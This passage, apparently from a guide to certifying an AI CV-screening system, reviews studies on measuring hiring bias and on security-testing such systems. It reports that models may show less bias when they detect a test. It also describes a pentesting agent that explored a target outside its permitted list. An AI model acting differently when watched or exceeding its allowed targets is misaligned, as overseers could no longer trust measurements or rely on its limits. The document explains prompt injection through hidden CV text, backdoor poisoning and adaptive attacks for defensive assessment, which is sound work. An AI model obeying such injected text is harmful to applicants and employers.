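A system can treat people differently in one kind of output and not in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

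Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The suggested jobs differed less, but included slightly more management posts for men. The recommendations for women used more adjectives conveying warmth and fewer conveying assertiveness.

However, the names were only part of the cause, because the researchers had also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When they varied these descriptions separately on 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap in cases where they had a detectable effect. The difference in adjectives also shrank sharply once the researchers excluded words they had put into the CVs themselves. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

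Written output can also affect a later decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing the name altered how model-written CV summaries framed the applicant, and that these changes made later hiring judgements less stable. If recruiters see summaries from the CV-screening system, the tester should ask experienced recruiters to make decisions from both versions of each summary, with the names hidden.

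For agents, the tester compares actions. Morla and colleagues recorded whether models advanced an applicant, what score they gave and whether they asked for more information. Across 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, the only consistent group differences were small ones in hiring, where applicants with names suggesting White men scored lowest. But none of the models used a tool. To test an agent version of the CV-screening system, the laboratory would need a copy of the email and calendar tools that can't contact real people. It could then compare who received an invitation, how soon, and what else the agent asked for.

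### An atlas of agent choices

Testers who write every scenario themselves tend to find only the bias they expect. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) instead drew everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey and paired them with race, gender identity or political ideology, making 804 combinations. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The same model then played 20 invented people from each group, and the researchers compared the groups' choices.

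The researchers kept 506 cases with a statistically significant difference. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other ideological groups did. In 48.6% of cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, which looks more like stereotyping than a realistic group. When they ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices had the same relative order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively.

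The study doesn't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. They discarded scenarios with small early differences, tried again up to three times and did not adjust the p-values for the repeated attempts. Four independent attempts at the 5% level could produce about 150 of the 506 cases by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them, but any single case needs a fresh test. The runs on other models reused the original scenarios and characters, so any stereotypes written into those would have carried over.

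The agents were also playing members of a group rather than dealing with them. For the CV-screening system, the results are mainly a source of ideas for tests. For example, an agent that associates a group with informal communication might text those applicants instead of sending a formal email, leaving them with a poorer record if they wanted to complain.

The researchers then asked 500 American adults which of two cases more deserved review, and collected 8,010 choices. Participants who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some accepted stereotypes as realistic. In one case, female characters were more likely to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought women would behave that way. A panel like this can help an assessor choose what to investigate, but it shouldn't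 decide which differences are acceptable.

### Auditing individual decisions

Changed inputs can also help an employer choose which decisions to review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to score and sort applications. The tool replaces the features that reveal an applicant's group with those of the favoured group, scores the application again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes.

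Barach's main test used American census records, with an income above $50,000 as a proxy for success at the screening stage. The outcome changed for 8.0% of people. The size of the change in score identified these cases with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed case ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

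This result is less impressive than it looks because the score and the definition of a changed case come from the same calculation. An auditor who has scored an application twice already knows whether the outcome changed. Nearly nine in ten of the changed cases were people who advanced but would have been rejected after the substitution. Only 0.9% of people were rejected but would otherwise have advanced.

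The figures for directing human review are more useful. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score found 55% of the people who had lost out, compared with 6% when reviewers chose by group. Finding 80% of these people required reviewing 34% of decisions. Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449. The ratio remained far below 0.80 because features such as education and working hours also differed between the sexes.

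Barach tested simple statistical models trained for the study, not a commercial hiring system or a language model. A CV has no single field for sex or ethnic origin that a tool could change, so testing the CV-screening system this way would mean rewriting each CV, which is harder to do well.

### Names and unnatural CVs

A name can suggest social class, religion or nationality as well as race and sex. Morla and colleagues found that when models inferred social class from the test names, their inferences closely followed the race each name was meant to suggest. If results vary widely between names from the same group, the system may be reacting to something other than race. A careful tester uses many names for each group, reports the spread, and includes pairs in which both names come from the same group. It also helps to vary signs of class, such as the applicant's address, separately.

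Testers also have to choose names that suit the country. In India, they would need to consider caste, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on its effect. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

Changing only the name can also produce an odd CV, such as one with a man's name and a captaincy of the women's rowing team. But adding more clues to the applicant's group can make some groups more obvious than others. Keita and colleagues found that models identified the group at least 98.5% of the time for the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the White versions. The tester should ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to guess each applicant's group and pick out CVs that look edited. A program can then check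 that the versions differ only in the intended details.

Many testers will use a language model to write the CVs. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) recommend writing neutral CVs first and adding the group signals separately, so that the model doesn't also change the qualifications. They also suggest using one model family to write the CVs and another to score them, in case a model scores its own style higher.

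A system that assesses CVs still needs to be tested for bias even if names are removed first. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites evidence that models can work out an applicant's ethnic origin from other details.

### Wording and order

Small changes in the prompt can alter the measured bias. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how they labelled the options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. In the median case, format explained 55% to 61% of the variation in bias scores across formats and repeated runs. Format could explain a large share of the variation even where scores changed little, but one model's age-bias score ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 on a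 scale from −1 to 1, and some of its other scores changed sign.

Measured bias can also depend on whether a model rates cases one at a time or ranks them side by side. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to judge requests for financial help. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating but penalised some groups when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, they could also rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk found.

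The researchers found that candidates listed first ranked slightly higher. This effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the data were too imprecise to show that it was really larger. In another test, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the groups had been assigned different applications. After the researchers corrected this, the difference was 0.01 points.

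For the CV-screening system, the laboratory should use the vendor's real prompt, add a few reasonable variations, and rotate the order of applicants whenever the system compares them. It should also check that every group has the same mix of CVs. If the vendor later switches from scoring CVs to ranking them, the earlier result no longer applies.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if its input looks like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six models to choose pronouns for people with various physical features. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question, the models used "they" more often and "he" less often. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides more direct evidence, although it tested bias from models' own values rather than demographic bias. Telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced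 the measured bias.

Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 between people asking for help. The gap between racial groups was $36 when only the names in the requests differed, but $121 when the requests also differed in other ways. One explanation is that the models detected the names-only test, which was more obvious, and suppressed a preference.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results make this harder to conclude. The models they tested described the obvious tests as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time without prompting, and always ranked the identical applicants equally. But the models also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, so the equal ranks could simply mean that the models detected no relevant difference.

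In either case, showing the model identical CVs side by side reveals little. The tester should submit them separately or mix them with CVs of varying quality. Afterwards, the tester can ask the model in an open question what the task was for. Multiple-choice questions are less reliable. Given a list of purposes, the models labelled 74% of tasks with no demographic contrast as fairness tests, about the same as the 70% for disguised bias tests. When they answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests.

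The tester also needs to check that a disguised test can still detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences to their results to see whether the analysis would find them. The analysis measured an artificial difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. A laboratory should report this detection limit with any finding of no bias.

### Automated graders

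People cannot read thousands of written recommendations, so testers often use another language model to judge which of two texts is more favourable. *Beyond the Name* points out that these judgements depend on how the options are presented, and that a grader that cannot declare a tie has to pick a winner even when the texts are equally good.

The tester can find these problems by swapping the order of the texts or by submitting the same text twice. A grader that prefers the first text in both orders is reacting to position. The tester should also remove names and pronouns before grading, allow ties, use a grader from a different model family, and have several people grade a random sample independently.

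Simple word counts can also mislead. Keita and colleagues put the word "strong" only into male CVs, so removing each CV's own words from its recommendation would have treated men and women differently. They therefore removed the same words from both versions. As a check, they copied each male recommendation into the female version and confirmed that the measured difference was zero.

### Benchmarks and real use

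There are several reasons to doubt that a good benchmark score from the language model's supplier shows that the CV-screening system is fair. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings for accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in commercial model releases.

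A good BBQ score can also hide a preference. When a question doesn't give enough information, the correct answer is "can't tell". *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) explains that a model that always gives this answer scores zero for bias, even if the probabilities it assigns to the other answers consistently favour the stereotype. The CV-screening system can't avoid the choice this way because it has to recommend or reject every applicant.

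Model settings can also affect the results of bias tests. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on step-by-step reasoning changed the results of an implicit-bias test, but cautioned that the models might only have become better at that test.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard bias tests with more realistic tasks, in which seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users and language exercises. The standard tests picked the least biased model for these tasks no more often than chance, and results from one writing task did little to predict results from the others.

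None of these studies compares benchmark scores with decisions about real applicants, so we know little about how well the scores predict bias in hiring, and employers so far have little reason to rely on them. A certifier should ask for paired tests of the complete system with the vendor's own prompt and settings, then compare the results with outcome data once employers have used the system.

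## Testing for security vulnerabilities

EN 304 223 requires a security test but mostly doesn't specify what it must include, so the scheme for the CV-screening system needs its own procedure. The assessor first lists what needs protection and who might attack it, then defines what counts as a breach. The tests cover the ordinary software, the model and its data, and the complete system with its tools. The assessor rates each weakness, reports it privately to the vendor and tests again after the repair.

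The assessor first lists what needs protection, who might attack it, and what would count as a breach. The tests cover the ordinary software, the model and its data, and the complete system with its tools. The assessor rates each weakness, reports it privately to the vendor, and tests again after the repair.

### Assets, attackers and types of attack

The CV-screening system's main assets are its recommendations, the applicants' personal data, the vendor's instructions to the model, and the service itself, which has to be running when a vacancy closes. The attackers named in the scope statement are applicants and the people who write CVs for them. They can't change the vendor's program.

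An assessor can check this list for gaps against *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to stop the system working, corrupt its output, obtain private information or, with generative AI, make it produce something its owner forbids. The taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI separately. The CV-screening system uses a generative model to make a prediction about each applicant, so its assessor should go through both parts.

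| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect on the CV-screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the material that trains or adjusts the model | The model favours CVs that mention a certain training company |
| Crafted input | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | An unqualified applicant gets a high score |
| Data extraction | Draws private information out of the model or connected records | A summary contains another applicant's details |
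| Model extraction | Queries the model many times to copy it | A CV-writing firm practises on its own copy |
| Indirect prompt injection | Places instructions in material that the model reads | A hidden line turns a rejection into a recommendation |
| Supply-chain compromise | Tampers with a component that the vendor gets from someone else | The program that reads PDF files contains a planted weakness |

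Attackers can combine these attacks. The vendor might limit each applicant to three submissions, but someone with a copy of the model can try thousands of CVs on it and submit only the best one. Poisoning is particularly hard to find because it can plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen trigger word or pattern appears. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never use it.

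Prompt injection works because a generative model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The vendor's instructions and the applicant's CV both reach the model as text, with nothing that reliably separates them. When the injected instruction arrives indirectly, as in a CV, the victim is often the user, in this case the recruiter. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against these attacks. They suggest that designers assume an injection can succeed and limit the damage, for instance by using separate models with different permissions. The model that reads CVs would then have no access to other applicants' records.

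### What counts as a breach

In a penetration test, authorised testers attack a system to show what a real attacker could achieve. They traditionally prove success by reaching restricted data, gaining extra privileges or taking control of a machine. A hidden instruction in a CV can cause an AI screening tool to recommend the wrong person for interview without any of these, because the applicant submits the file through the normal upload process.

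Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (July 2026) argued in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that such cases call for a new success criterion. Under their definition, an attacker has penetrated an AI system if they can feasibly make it behave in a way that violates an operational objective, meaning an outcome the system is supposed to preserve. Taking over a computer still counts as one way to do this. The tester must also state what access the attacker has.

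One paper gives the example of an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants text on a web page that the assistant later reads, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert, so no analyst looks at it. The paper proposes six steps for testing such a system, and these steps carry over easily to a nursing application.

1. State the objective. The system must not recommend an applicant who lacks a nursing licence, whatever else the file contains.
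2. Identify the AI's relevant behaviour, which here means the score, the written summary and the recommendation.
3. List the places where an applicant can influence that behaviour, including visible text, hidden text and the file's properties.
4. Define failure before testing. A recommendation counts, and so does a summary that mentions a licence the applicant doesn't have.
5. Run the CV without the hidden instruction and then with it, several times each, under recorded settings.
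6. Report how the applicant's action led to the failure, how often it happened and what could prevent it.

If the system rejects the clean CV in all 20 runs but recommends the altered one in 7 of 20, the tester reports a confirmed penetration, because the applicant had realistic access, the altered file caused the change, and the result defeats the objective. If the attack worked only with one setting of the text extractor, Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call it conditional. If the score rose but the applicant still fell below the cut-off, they would call it a behavioural susceptibility. If the system recommended the clean CV too, the problem would be one of quality, not security. The fifth possible outcome is no observed penetration under the stated conditions.

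The definition has a weakness, because almost any successful deception could violate an objective. For example, an applicant who openly claims a false licence also gets an undeserved recommendation, but checking licences is the employer's job. The scheme has to exclude some deceptions, but evidence on what applicants do suggests that it should cover more than instructions.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 196,682 real CVs for hidden content. The recruitment software company hireEZ, which employs one of the researchers, supplied the data. About 1% of the CVs contained hidden material, and over 90% of those contained no instructions, only lists of skills, job requirements or invented experience. Some applicants had hidden such material as early as 2019, presumably to fool keyword searches.

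The security criterion in the scheme for the CV-screening system covers only hidden instructions, so it would miss most of this. The owner should add a second claim, that qualifications hidden from a human reader do not improve an applicant's result. The security test does not need to cover lies that a human reader can see.

### Testing the software, the model and the whole system

Testers start with the ordinary software because a flaw there can make the AI tests irrelevant. They check whether one employer can open job applications sent to another, whether a damaged file can crash the text extractor, and whether the vendor has left old components unpatched. The scope statement excludes break-ins at the model's supplier, but the vendor still needs to protect its own account with that supplier.

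The assessor asks where the model's training data came from, who can change it, and how the vendor checks that a downloaded component is the one its supplier released. Testers can also query the model without the vendor's filters to see how much of the defence depends on them. They can also try to extract personal data from the model. If the vendor rents the model over the internet, the assessor can't inspect its internals or training data and should state this in the report.

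The tests of the complete system use the real text extractor, instructions, cut-off score and tools. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compares each altered CV with the same CV without the attack. It counts the attack as successful only if the screener obeys the instruction, the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict improves to the most favourable one. This stops testers from counting hidden instructions that had no effect.

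Barach's results also show why a laboratory needs to test the real model. On 104 invented documents, filters that removed suspicious content still let 16.7% of attacks succeed. Marking the CV as data and telling the screener not to follow anything inside the marked block reduced this to zero. But the screener was a simple simulation that looked for instructions only outside that block, so its design guaranteed this result. A real language model may follow an instruction inside the block.

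For an agent version, the testers connect copies of the email and calendar tools and check whether a CV can make the agent contact the wrong person or reveal someone's data. If the agent keeps notes, they also need to test across several sessions, because an instruction in a CV read on Monday might enter those notes and affect applicants screened on Friday. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found that none of ten security benchmarks for agents covers attacks that persist from one session to another. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an attack and checking for its effect.

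### The statistics of a clean result

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> = 0.0099, or about 1%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which also gives the 0.5% limit for the scheme's 600 attempts.

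Attackers can try more than once. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. If Zhang and colleagues' figures apply, an employer with 10,000 applications might receive about 100 CVs with hidden content, of which perhaps five to ten would contain instructions. At 1% each, the chance that at least one works is between 5% and 10%. But once applicants start sharing a wording that works, the attempts are no longer independent and most of them could succeed.

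The red team's attempts may not be independent either. Suppose its 300 attempts consist of 30 wordings, each tried on ten CVs, and each wording works on every CV or on none. The team has then made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5%. A laboratory should therefore report the number of distinct methods and wordings as well as the total number of attempts.

Attack success rates from different laboratories are often hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on rates that do not measure the same thing. For example, if each attempt against a system has a 5% chance of success, a laboratory that counts single attempts will report about 5%. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts, and counts a success if any of them works, will report about 40%.

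The bound also covers only attacks like those the team tried. *RAISED*, a 2026 paper on a defence against prompt injection, rightly limits its claim to fixed attacks. The researchers also ran a program that was supposed to improve its attacks by learning from the model's responses, but it received no signal it could learn from. The paper therefore does not count the failed search as evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attackers.

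### Attackers who adapt, and the cost of false alarms

Chu surveyed 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 on the security of AI agents. Chu criticised most evaluations for using a fixed attack strategy. Real attackers watch how the system responds and revise their attacks, so Chu asked researchers to report results for both fixed and adaptive attackers.

Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences on one small model. The success rates averaged 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025 in which adaptive attackers beat every defence. One study covered eight defences,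 with success rates above 50%, and the other covered twelve, with success rates above 90%.

More recent models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most resistant model withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker was allowed the most queries. A test result therefore means little unless the laboratory also reports how many queries the attacker had.

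*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups for keeping a secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This works for secrets because a program can search for a known piece of text. It would help less with the CV-screening system's main task, because an undeserved recommendation looks the same as a deserved one.

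Chu's other main criticism is that published evaluations consistently omit false alarms. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate activity is impractical. If ten of 1,000 CVs contained attacks, it would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 396 honest applicants.

Zhang and colleagues measured this problem on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden material. DataSentinel, a general-purpose detector, found 87 of the 100, but fewer than 1% of the CVs it flagged were malicious, so it must have flagged thousands of harmless ones. Two other detectors, PromptGuard and PromptArmor, raised few false alarms but found only five and seven of the 100. The researchers also built two detectors that compare what a person sees on the page with what a machine extracts. In a separate check, an estimated 86% and 93% of the CVs these flagged were malicious.

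Even these detectors wrongly flag some people, often because of decorative text, unusual headers or leftovers from file conversion. A filter can also introduce bias, so the laboratory should rerun the bias tests with the filter on. Vassilev and colleagues warn that making a model more resistant to attack can reduce its accuracy and fairness.

### A comparison with 3,250 attack scenarios

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi et al., 2025) shows that testing AI and software weaknesses together is valuable, but that the results are difficult to interpret. The researchers ran 3,250 attack scenarios against agents that were built on seven language models and used tools from finance and healthcare. They compared two ways of connecting a model to its tools. In function calling, the developer describes the tools within each request to the model. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP),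 the tools run on separate servers behind a common interface.

About 40% of the attacks used one technique, 30% combined several, and 30% formed chains that passed through successive parts of the system.

| Attack success rate | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 73.5% | 62.6% |
| Attacks on the surrounding software | 88.0% | 57% |
| Attacks on the language model | 59% | 68.3% |
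| Single technique | 56% | 60% |
| Combined techniques | 70% | 51.3% |
| Chains of up to five steps | Up to 95% | 91% to 96% |

Function calling was more vulnerable to attacks on its software, and MCP to attacks on its model. The combined attacks also revealed weaknesses that separate tests would have missed. Attempts to overload the service failed when made alone because the cloud provider blocked them, but some succeeded when the researchers embedded them in a prompt injection. This is a reason for the CV-screening system's software testers and AI testers to work as one team.

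The figures are less useful. The researchers used default settings with no added protection, and the models are now old. Another AI model judged the results, although it agreed well with human experts on the 300 cases checked. The study also gives two different sets of success rates for simple attacks; 45.3% and 38.7% appear in a later comparison.

For one group of models using function calling, the reported success rate rises from 35% for one step to 95% for a chain of five. It should fall, because the study's own formula multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The researchers may have counted a success at any step as a success for the whole chain, since five independent tries at 35% would produce at least one success 88% of the time. Some scenarios also assume that the attacker can intercept connections or add tools, which a job applicant can't do.

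### Automated testing agents

In 2026, testers can give much of this work to AI agents that choose an attack, observe the result and try something else. The adaptive attacks on secrets described above came from such an agent, which revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Few laboratories could pay people to do this after every software update. Automation also makes it practical to repeat a whole test, which is necessary because the results vary between runs.

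*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attack runs against a single target with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs but never reused login details it had found, so it could miss attacks that depend on them. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 56% but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. If an agent has a 56% success rate, a single run misses the weakness 44% of the time, while three independent runs all miss it about 9% of the time. An auditor should therefore ask for repeated runs, preferably with more than one model.

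Some of the runs that used Claude crashed because the service was overloaded and the testing program did not retry. A laboratory that counted such runs as attacks the target had resisted would overstate the target's security.

Testing agents can also report weaknesses that don't exist or attack systems they have no permission to touch. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes five requirements for the software that controls these agents. An auditor could use the requirements as a list of evidence to demand.

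- Each finding comes with raw evidence, such as the target's actual response, and a check outside the model accepts it. Agreement from another language model does not count.
- The software reduces an exaggerated finding to what the evidence supports, without deleting the part that is true.
- It calculates severity from the evidence by a fixed method.
- Program code enforces a signed list of permitted targets, so the limits don't depend on the agent following its instructions.
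- A log records every action in a way that reveals later changes, and someone outside the testing system holds a record that can expose a complete rewrite.

Dos Santos tested the last two requirements on his own open-source tool, NeuroSploit. The tool rejected forged permissions and flagged expired ones, but when he gave it a main target outside the permitted list, it began exploring it anyway, so he rated the tool as only partly meeting the requirement. An auditor can repeat this check in a few minutes by giving the agent a harmless target outside the permitted list.

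A testing agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads text from the system it is attacking. Dos Santos says his framework reduces this risk but does not remove it. The auditor should have a person reproduce a sample of the findings and review some of the runs that found nothing.

### Rating, reporting and fixing weaknesses

A severity rating should reflect both how often an attack works and how much harm it does. A hidden instruction that occasionally produces a recommendation may rate low if the recruiter catches it by checking the licence. An instruction that makes the agent send another applicant's medical details to a stranger is severe even if it works only once in 100 attempts.

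Testers often stop before causing real harm, but that shouldn't make a weakness look minor. Dos Santos recommends two ratings, one for the damage the tester demonstrated and one for the damage that could follow. If a tester gets an AI agent to send invented data to a test address, the first rating covers that message and the second covers the real records the agent could have sent.

The laboratory reports the details privately, using a contact and a secure channel that both sides agreed on before the test. It leaves working attack text out of the public summary. If the weakness lies in the language model, the model's supplier also needs to know, because other products may have the same weakness. The parties should agree on a deadline for the repair. For a severe weakness, the vendor may have to switch off the affected function immediately.

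Blocking only the exact wording that the red team used is a poor fix. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend controls at several points. For the CV-screening system, these could mean removing text that a reader can't see, limiting the agent's tools and requiring a person's approval before the agent sends personal data.

The retest should include the original attack, new attacks by testers who know about the repair, and ordinary CVs to check for false alarms and bias. The scheme doesn't let a vendor retake a test with the same CVs, so the laboratory needs 600 new attempts before it can state the 0.5% bound.

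### Why mathematical guarantees remain narrow

It would be better to prove that no attack can work. Researchers can do this for some small models with a robustness certificate, which is a mathematical proof and is unrelated to the certificates that certification bodies issue. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) explains how proofs and attacks complement each other. An attack gives a lower bound on the largest change in output that an attacker could cause with a permitted set of changes to the input, and a proof gives an upper bound.

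Suppose the best known attack raises an applicant's score by 12 points, and a proof shows that no permitted change could raise it by more than 70. The largest possible increase is then between 12 and 70 points, which is too wide a range to help an employer. Finding the exact value would take too much computation for most practical systems, and the methods for narrowing the range scale badly to large models.

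Proofs are also harder for language because they need a precise set of permitted changes. For images, researchers can allow each pixel to change by a small amount. But an applicant can add a whole paragraph anywhere in a CV, and a proof that changing three characters never alters the recommendation would not cover even an added sentence. When the output is text, researchers also lack a reliable measure of how much two answers differ in meaning.

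Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting crafted inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, so detecting attacks instead of resisting them doesn't avoid the problem. They also note that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, is so expensive that industries such as aviation use it mainly where regulations require it.

Guarantees about the program around the model are more practical. If the code lets the agent send email only to the address on the current applicant's record, no wording in a CV can make it write to anyone else, provided the code is correct and the attacker can't alter the record. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to test such controls against an attacker who knows the rules. Testers also report how much useful work the agent can still do and how often it asks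 a person for approval. But these controls can't guarantee that the agent's recommendation is right.

### What a bounded claim can say

A tester can show only that particular attacks failed, so a certificate shouldn't call an AI system "secure". An assessor can still make a narrower, useful claim. Safe ratings, for example, have long stated how many minutes the door resisted a skilled team with specified tools.

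For the CV-screening system, the claim might read:

In November 2026, four testers who had read the vendor's instructions to the model attacked release 4.2. They hid instructions in CVs to try to turn a rejection into a recommendation. None of their 600 attempts, each worded differently, succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate for attacks like these is 0.5%. In a separate search, the testers and an automated agent used 20,000 queries to look for a wording that worked reliably, and found none. The filter wrongly flagged 12 of 2,000 harmless CVs. The tests did not cover hidden qualifications, tampering with the model's training data or break-ins at its supplier.

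The claim includes a percentage only for the 600 planned attempts. In the adaptive search, each query depended on the results of earlier ones, so the simple formula for independent attempts doesn't apply. The employer can instead use the number of queries to see how much effort failed to break the system, though an attacker who puts in more effort might still succeed.

An employer can use this information to compare the claim with a competitor's 50 fixed attacks, or decide not to connect the system to its payroll records because nobody tested that connection. Knowing that hidden qualifications remain untested, it can also have a recruiter check every recommended nurse's licence against the official register.

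## Issuing the certificate and keeping it valid when the system changes

After testing, the certification body has to decide whether to issue a certificate, what it should state and what would end it. The last decision is the hardest for an AI system because the system keeps changing.

### From test results to a decision

Suppose the laboratory tested release 4.1 of the CV-screening system in September 2026 and found three nonconformities.

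| Finding | Grade | Needed before a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of 600 hidden instructions worked; the scheme allows one | Major | A repair and a new test |
| For engineering posts in French, the women's impact ratio was 0.84, with a lower confidence limit of 0.79 | Major | A repair and a new test |
| The vendor has no record of who approved one edit to its instructions to the model | Minor | A plan with a date |

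The grades "major" and "minor" come from management system certification. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certification body must verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected before it certifies, but it can accept a plan to correct a minor one. A product scheme can be stricter and treat every missed pass mark as major, so that good results for nurses can't make up for a failure among engineers.

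The vendor then looks for causes and finds that its instructions list the French job title "ingénieur" but not the feminine form, "ingénieure". It corrects the list, improves the filter for hidden text and calls the result release 4.2. Either repair could affect any CV, so the laboratory repeats all the tests in November with new CVs and 600 new attacks.

Retests give a poor system more chances to pass by luck. If the true impact ratio is exactly 0.80, the system has about a 5% chance of passing the bias test for one occupation and language. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 23%. The scheme should therefore require evidence of a real repair before each retest and publish the earlier failures.

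ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certification body to assign the decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation. This person can grant the certificate, refuse it or narrow its scope. If the French engineering test had failed again, the body could have certified the other five combinations and listed the sixth as an exclusion.

### What the certificate should state

The table compares an accurate certificate for release 4.2 with a misleading one.

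| Item | Accurate text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Release 4.2, with the supplier's language model dated 3 August 2026 | The CV-screening system |
| Use | Recommending whom to interview for nursing, engineering and office posts, from CVs in English or French; a recruiter decides | Recruitment |
| Requirements | The scheme's criteria for impact ratio and hidden instructions, first edition | Leading international AI standards |
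| Bias | Prepared CVs with comparable qualifications. Lowest impact ratio in any occupation and language: sex 0.87, ethnic group 0.86, age 0.89, disability 0.90. All lower 95% limits are at least 0.80 | Free from bias |
| Security | None of 600 hidden instructions worked (upper 95% limit 0.5%). A further 20,000 adaptive queries found no reliable attack. The filter wrongly flagged 12 of 2,000 harmless CVs | Secure against prompt injection |
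| Exclusions | Other languages and posts, automatic rejection, hidden qualifications, tampering with training data, attacks by the vendor's staff, break-ins at the model's supplier | None stated |
| Earlier results | Release 4.1 failed both criteria in September 2026 | None stated |
| Validity | From 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027, unless a listed change ends it sooner; the public register shows the current status | Certified 2026 |

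An employer that wants to screen drivers from Spanish CVs would find no reason for caution in the misleading version, but would learn from the accurate one that nobody has tested that use.

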